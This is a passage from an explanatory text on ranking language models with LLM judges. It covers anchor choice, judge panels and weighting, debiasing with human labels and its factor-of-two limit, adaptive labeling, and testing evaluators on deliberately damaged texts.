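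Pairwise verdicts also don't say whether a text is good enough to publish, only whether it is better than another. The method in the last row, which Lawrence and colleagues propose, gets around this. A language model writes five examples, from the worst it can produce (1) to the best (5). The judge then compares the new text with each example i, and the score is

s = Σ i × [P(better than example i) − P(worse than example i)]

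A text that is certainly better than all five gets 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 points. This creates a ceiling when the systems are stronger than the model that wrote the examples. If two systems' texts always beat all five examples, both get 15 points, however different they are in quality.

### Choosing a common opponent

Comparing every pair of 22 systems on 750 prompts takes 173,250 comparisons, while comparing the others with just one of them, the anchor, takes about 16,000. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* tried each of 22 models as the anchor, with five different judges, and found that middling models generally gave the best rankings. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, the ranking had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.957 with the same judge's ranking from all pairs. With o3, the strongest model, as the anchor, τ was 0.818. Against the Chatbot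 Arena ranking, τ was 0.514 with Gemma as the anchor and 0.324 with o3.

The strongest model is a poor anchor because it wins too often. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons gave no information about which of the others was better. A very weak anchor is also uninformative because it loses too often.

The Bradley–Terry model shows how much the choice of anchor can matter. Suppose A's strength is 0.25 and B's is −0.25. Against an anchor with a strength of 0, A wins 56% of the time and B 44%, a gap of 12 points. Against an anchor with a strength of 3, they win 6.0% and 3.7% of the time, a gap of 2.3 points. Random error is also smaller at such low win rates, but if the comparisons are independent, separating A from B equally reliably still takes five to six times as many prompts with the stronger anchor. Comparing A directly with B would take about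 half as many prompts as using the anchor with a strength of 0.

The choice of anchor can matter as much as the choice of judge. Qwen3 8B was the weakest of the five judges, but its ranking with the best anchor had a τ of 0.410 against the Arena ranking. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B reached only 0.371 with its worst anchor. The best anchor is known only in hindsight, so a developer can't count on the whole gain. But a trial with ten prompts and a few models was enough to identify the least informative anchors.

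An anchor is middling only relative to the systems being ranked. One that suited last year's systems may lose nearly every comparison with this year's, and a weak judge's own answers would be a bad anchor for stronger systems for the same reason. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* recommends choosing a stronger anchor as the systems improve, or using none when there are three or fewer systems, since comparing every pair then takes no more comparisons than using an anchor.

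Separating close systems takes many prompts, even with a good anchor. Suppose that on prompts where A and B get different results against the anchor, A does better 55% of the time. Detecting this with 80% probability takes 617 such prompts. With the most informative anchor, 61% of prompts produced different results, so the test would need about 1,000 prompts in total. With o3 as the anchor, it would need nearly 1,400.

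### When more judges help

A panel of judges improves a ranking only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's bias varies from system to system with a standard deviation of σ, and any two judges' biases have a correlation of ρ. The average of K judges then has a bias with a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If the judges' biases have a standard deviation (σ) of 5 points and are independent, averaging the scores of five judges reduces the standard deviation to 2.2 points. If the correlation between the biases (ρ) is 0.5, the same panel only reduces it to 3.9 points, and even an unlimited number of such judges would leave 3.5 points.

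Voting also improves accuracy only when judges are right more often than not. If three independent judges each choose the better answer 65% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 43% of the time. A panel can therefore be less accurate than a single judge on questions that most of its members tend to get wrong.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human ratings better than one large judge. But in *CulturalRiddles*, two judges shared about two thirds of their errors. They were lenient towards the strongest models, and both accepted 9.0% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. Averaging their verdicts would not remove these shared errors.

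A second judge can still help find debatable answers, though it can't reveal mistakes that both judges make. When the two judges disagreed about whether an answer to a riddle was right, human annotators also disagreed in 27% of cases, more than eight times as often as when the judges agreed.

Combining older metrics offers even less benefit, because they agree with each other more than with human judgments. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) compared metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore on nine datasets of summaries, translations, dialogue and image descriptions. It measured how often two evaluators ranked a pair of systems in opposite orders on the same text. On average, two automatic metrics disagreed on 20% of pairs, two human criteria (such as readability and faithfulness to the content) on 16%, and a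 metric and a human criterion on 35%.

The metrics agreed with one another much more than with people. Colombo and colleagues also trained a model to predict human ratings from all the metrics, but its predictions rarely correlated with the ratings above 0.4 on new texts. Reporting several of these metrics therefore adds little evidence that a ranking is right. The study predates language-model judges, so a mixed panel of metrics and judges might do better. Its figures also come from rankings on single texts rather than averages over many.

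### Weighting judges without labels

If some judges are much better than others, giving them all the same weight wastes information. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* estimates the weights from the judges' verdicts alone. It adds a *discrimination* parameter γ_k for each judge k to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k(s_i − s_j)))

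The model estimates the systems' strengths s and the judges' γ values together by finding the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. A judge gets a high γ if it consistently prefers the systems with higher estimated strengths, and a γ near 0 if its verdicts look random.

In a test with eight judges, Kimi K2 Thinking received a γ of 3.5, which means that it prefers the stronger of two systems 97% of the time when their strengths differ by 1. Qwen2.5 7B received 1.4 (81%), and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs received 0.05 (51%). The small Qwen model therefore contributed useful information, unlike the much larger Llama model, which contributed almost none.

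In another test, ten judges compared 20 early Chatbot Arena models. Weighting the judges raised their ranking's Spearman correlation with the human-vote ranking from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first. GPT-4's first place could be luck, though, because its estimated strength was 0.728 and the runner-up's was 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.2. The high correlation without weights also shows that these models were fairly easy to rank, since they ranged from GPT-4 to the original LLaMA.

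The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the systems' strengths and the judges' γ values are taken into account. If the judges share a bias, the estimated ranking can reflect that bias instead of quality. Suppose four of five judges favour long answers and the fifth favours accurate ones. If the longer answers are usually less accurate, the model will probably rank the systems by length and give the four judges high weights and the fifth a low one. A judge's γ value measures how well its verdicts fit the estimated ranking, whether or not that ranking is correct. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* recommends choosing judges from several model families, which should reduce shared biases but can't remove a bias that all the families share.

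## How many human labels does a trustworthy ranking still need?

Only ground truth can reveal a bias that all the judges share, and on most tasks people have to supply it by labelling outputs. *Debiasing* reduces the number of labels needed. The judge scores many of a system's outputs, people label a few, and the labels are used to estimate the judge's bias and remove it from the scores. This corrects the scores even if the judge is poor, but people must then label almost as many outputs as they would without a judge.

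### Measuring the bias and removing it

Suppose a judge marks 10,000 of a system's outputs as right or wrong and accepts 7,600, a score of 76%. People and the judge then mark another 200 outputs, drawn at random. People accept 160 (80%) and the judge accepts 152 (76%), so the judge's score on this sample is 4 points too low. Adding 4 points to the judge's score on the original 10,000 outputs gives a corrected score of 80%.

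Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. If s is the human label and s̃ the judge's mark, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

The first sum covers the N outputs that only the judge marked, and the second covers the n outputs that people also labelled. On average, the first term equals the judge's expected score, and the second equals the true score minus the judge's expected score. Adding them cancels the judge's expected score and leaves the true score, whatever mistakes the judge makes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this holds for any number of labels. But the labelled outputs must be a random sample from the system being evaluated, since the judge may have a different bias on another system.

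Using human labels to correct a judge's scores can give an unbiased estimate that is less precise than the average of the human labels alone. Suppose the system's true score is 80%, and the judge accepts 85% of its right outputs and rejects 60% of its wrong ones, so the judge is right on 80% of all outputs. Even if the judge marks an unlimited number of outputs, the corrected estimate from n human labels has a variance of (0.20 − 0.04²)/n, or about 0.198/n, where 0.20 is the judge's error rate and 0.04 is the size of its bias. The average of the human labels alone has a variance of 0.80 × 0.20/n, or 0.16/n.

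The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

λ × θ̂ + (1 − λ) × average of the human labels

The best weight, about 0.39 here, lowers the variance to 0.132/n. It never makes the estimate less precise than the labels alone, because λ can always be set to 0, which removes the judge's contribution.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) first applied an equivalent method to generated text in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They collected about 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions, and used them to correct older metrics such as ROUGE. The method reduced the labels needed by only 7% to 13%. One reason is that the metrics often gave good answers low scores. In the question-answering data, 56% of the distinct answers were right but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE-L.

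Disagreement between people also limits the saving. Chaganty and colleagues show that their method reduces the number of labels by a factor of

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human rating, and γ is the variance due to disagreement between annotators divided by the variance in quality between outputs. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric would only halve the number of labels needed. When annotators instead edited each summary, with the amount of editing as its score, γ was 0.36, and a perfect metric could reduce the number of labels by a factor of 3.8. But an edited summary cost about $0.40 and a rating about $0.15, so editing may not save any money.

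### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit for judges that mark each output right or wrong. If people label a random sample, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels by a factor of more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's mark and the truth on single outputs. It depends on the system's true score b, the probability p that the judge accepts a right output, and the judge's average score m:

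ρ² = [b / (1 − b)] × (p − m)² / [m(1 − m)]

For the system above, this is (0.80/0.20) × (0.85 − 0.76)² / (0.76 × 0.24), or about 0.18, so the number of labels needed falls by a factor of 1.22 at most. At best, about 820 labels can replace 1,000, and having the judge mark more outputs can't lower that number.

Their main theorem concerns systems at least as good as the judge. If the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true score, ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge can save at most half the labels.

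A judge can't clearly identify a strong system's few mistakes if it makes at least as many of its own. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 outputs right, and the judge makes ten mistakes in marking them. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong outputs and also ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and the saving is a factor of 1.8. At worst, the judge accepts all 100 outputs, which provides no information about which ones are wrong.

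High agreement between a judge and human labels doesn't guarantee that the judge reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of its outputs at random. The judge agrees with the truth on 90.5% of outputs and its average score is exactly right, but its verdicts are useless for debiasing. The developer can't rely on the average score without checking it, because learning that the bias is zero takes as many labels as measuring the true score directly.

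The limit on savings is even lower when the judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers and the system correctly answers every question the judge does. Dorner and colleagues show that debiasing then reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 1.125, provided the judge is right more than half the time. In the earlier example where this kind of judge reversed the order of A and B, debiasing would correct the order but save only about 3% of the labels.

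### The savings with real models

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible reduction in human labels for several judges and systems on three benchmarks. On MMLU, they marked the other models against one model's answers. The reduction stayed below a factor of two, often far below, except when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model.

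On MT-Bench, GPT-4 compared answers by six models, and the majority vote of human experts counted as the truth. The saving in human labels came close to a factor of two for some models but never exceeded it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the saving stayed below a factor of two even when the strongest model in the test judged the weakest.

These figures assume that the judge marks an unlimited number of outputs, so real savings would be slightly smaller. All the models are now old, and newer judges may correlate more or less closely with the truth. But the theorem depends only on how the judge's agreement compares with the system's score.

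A judge can also express uncertainty by giving a graded score instead of a yes or no. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the evaluated model's answer. This further reduced the number of human labels needed for every model. The total reduction was still less than a factor of two for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which are slightly weaker. It was slightly more than a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. They also prove a factor-of-two limit for graded scores, using a measure of agreement that allows for uncertainty, but only for prediction-powered inference and not for every unbiased method.

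### What the limit means for a ranking

The theorem is about estimating a system's score without bias, so it does not show that a weak judge must rank systems incorrectly. A judge with the same bias on every system needs no labels to rank them correctly, but a developer usually can't tell whether the bias is equal without labels.

The next table estimates how many human labels per system are needed to order two systems correctly 95% of the time. It assumes that both systems are right about 80% of the time, that people label a separate random sample of each system's outputs, and that the judge marks an unlimited number of outputs.

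| True gap | Human labels only | With the judge in the example | With the largest saving for a weak judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| 5 points | 350 | 280 | 170 |
| 2 points | 2,200 | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| 1 point | 8,700 | 7,100 | 4,300 |

The number of human labels needed depends far more on the gap between the systems than on the judge. If the gap is half as large, a ranking needs four times as many labels, and using a weak judge can at best cut the number in half.

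Comparing two systems takes fewer human labels if both answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores and so affects their difference less. Dorner and colleagues show how much weight to give the judge's scores to estimate this difference as precisely as possible. However, a system can then have a different score in each comparison, so the comparisons may not form a consistent ranking. For example, A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A.

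### Ways round the limit

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system. A judge that makes half as many could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. A less capable judge can still make fewer mistakes than the system if grading is easier than the task, or if developers have enough data to train a specialised evaluator. But such data usually comes from older systems, so developers still have to check the evaluator on the new one.

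Giving the judge more information also helps, though not always enough to save many labels. Kumar and colleagues' judge detected factual errors in summaries much better when it could read the source article. If its error rates were the same for a summariser that gets 90% of sentences right, access to the article would raise the possible saving from about 1% of the labels to about 11%.

Another option is to divide the questions into groups and debias each group separately, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tried this with the 57 subjects in MMLU. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the saving in human labels was larger in most subjects than on the whole test, but it stayed below a factor of two in every subject. Even when the stronger models judged GPT-4, the saving exceeded a factor of two in only six subjects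 with Claude as the judge and one with Llama.

A larger saving is possible if the developer already knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Ordinary debiasing has to learn this from new labels for every system. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that if the error rates are known exactly, n human labels and N marks from the judge are worth as much as

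n + Nρ²

human labels. In the earlier example, 100 labels and 10,000 marks would then be worth nearly 1,900 labels. Without that knowledge, they would be worth at most 122.

Wrong error rates bring back the bias, though. Suppose a developer measures the judge on an older system and finds that it accepts 90% of right outputs and rejects 70% of wrong ones. On the new system, the true rates are still 85% and 60%, and the judge's average score is 76%. Using the old rates, the developer would estimate the new system's true score as

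(0.76 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 77%

The new system's true score is 80%, but it would rank below a rival whose true score is 78% and for which the old rates were correct.

Shen and colleagues therefore assume only that each error rate lies within a range, which they calculate from the labels on the new system. In the first example, 40 of the 200 labelled outputs are wrong. If the judge rejects 24 of those 40, the range for its rate of rejecting wrong outputs is roughly 51% to 68%. Their method then estimates the true score by finding the score and error rates that make the observed labels and marks most probable, with each error rate kept within its range. The estimate has a small bias in return for less random error, so the limit on unbiased methods doesn't apply.

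In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods, including prediction-powered inference. That is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. Handling outputs separately according to the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

The experiments don't show how well this works with a weak judge, because in both main tests the judge was much larger than the model it graded. In one, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged answers by Alpaca-7B. Shen and colleagues also measured errors in the scores of individual models, not in rankings.

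### Spending labels where the order is uncertain

A ranking doesn't need equally precise scores for every system. A few labels may be enough to order two systems that differ greatly in quality, which leaves more labels for systems that are close. *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) tests a method that uses labels this way.

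They first checked what happens when developers trust a metric's preferences without correcting them. For each pair of systems, human judgments and the metric each produced one of three verdicts: the first system is significantly better, the second is, or there is no significant difference. The table shows the results as percentages of system pairs, averaged over several metrics in each field.

| Field | Same verdict | Opposite winner | Metric missed a difference | Only the metric found a difference |
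| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 47 | 10 | 10 | 33 |
| Summaries (relevance) | 55 | 19 | 3 | 23 |
| Translation | 52 | 7 | 10 | 31 |

The metrics matched the human verdict on only about half the pairs of systems. For most of the other pairs, only the metric scores showed a difference. Some of these differences may be real, because the metrics scored at least 1,000 outputs per pair while people rated between 50 and 500. Others may come from the metric's bias.

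Deriu and colleagues correct the metric by using human labels to estimate how often it reports a win, draw or loss when people judge the result to be a win, and likewise for draws and losses. A statistical model combines these error rates with the metric's results to estimate the true shares of wins, draws and losses. The model also accounts for uncertainty in the error rates, which may be based on few labels. People label in batches, and labeling stops for a pair of systems once the model shows a significant difference between them.

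This procedure needed about 40% of the labels in the full human evaluation and never chose the opposite winner. It needed 43% without any metric and 38% with a simulated ideal one, so nearly all of the reduction came from stopping early on easy pairs rather than from the metrics. The metrics made different errors on different pairs of systems, so people had to label every pair separately to correct those errors.

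In translation, the procedure still found differences in 35% of pairs where the full human evaluation had found none. Deriu and colleagues suggest that the metrics' additional ratings made small differences detectable, but the figure was also 35% without a metric. Repeated testing is a likelier cause. The procedure tests each pair after every batch and stops at the first significant result, so chance differences have several opportunities to appear significant.

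Concentrating labels on close pairs also complicates debiasing because the labels are no longer a simple random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair. A vote on a pair with a 10% chance of selection counts five times as much as a vote on one with a 50% chance. The method also weights the judge separately for each pair, so it can ignore the judge's predictions where they are useless.

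The method gives each system a range of possible ranks. It calculates a confidence interval for the difference in score between each pair of systems, and treats one system as better than another only if the whole interval is above zero. For example, if one of five systems is clearly worse than one rival and clearly better than two, it must be second or third. Given enough data, all the ranges are correct at once with 95% confidence.

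Such ranges can be very wide. Sargent and colleagues cite the Arena leaderboard for maths in October 2026, where the top model could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th. The top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each. In their experiments, adding a judge to the human votes narrowed the ranges and established the order of more pairs of models.

A judge can also make it possible to run expensive models less often, which cut costs by up to 53% in simulations without making the scores less precise. But people need to keep voting on every pair at least some of the time. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of asking people about a pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can become precise at the usual speed as the total number of votes grows. This holds for any judge as long as human preferences are partly unpredictable.

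### Testing an evaluator without people

If developers can't afford human labels, they can test an evaluator on texts whose order of quality they already know. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had language models alter trusted reference texts at six levels of damage, from a paraphrase (level 0) to severe fabrications (level 5). A good evaluator should give lower scores as the damage increases.

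They tested several metrics in this way, ranked them by how well their scores followed the damage, and compared this ranking with one based on human ratings. On questions in Czech, the correlation between the two rankings reached 0.96. On summaries, it was 0.83 with one model and prompt but only 0.04 with another. For English-to-Czech translation, it was between 0.28 and 0.49. Eigler and colleagues point out that systems for this language pair are consistently good, which makes them hard to rank.

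The correlation was as high as 0.95 for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, but that figure is inflated because the standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters, so it did badly on both the damaged texts and the real translations.

Damaged texts can show that an evaluator detects certain errors. But the best text in the test is only a paraphrase of the reference, so the test can't show whether the evaluator would recognise writing better than the reference. If a new system writes that well, developers could damage its outputs to check whether the evaluator notices errors in better writing. To test whether the evaluator can identify an even better system, they would still need someone who can improve those outputs, or at least recognise an improvement.
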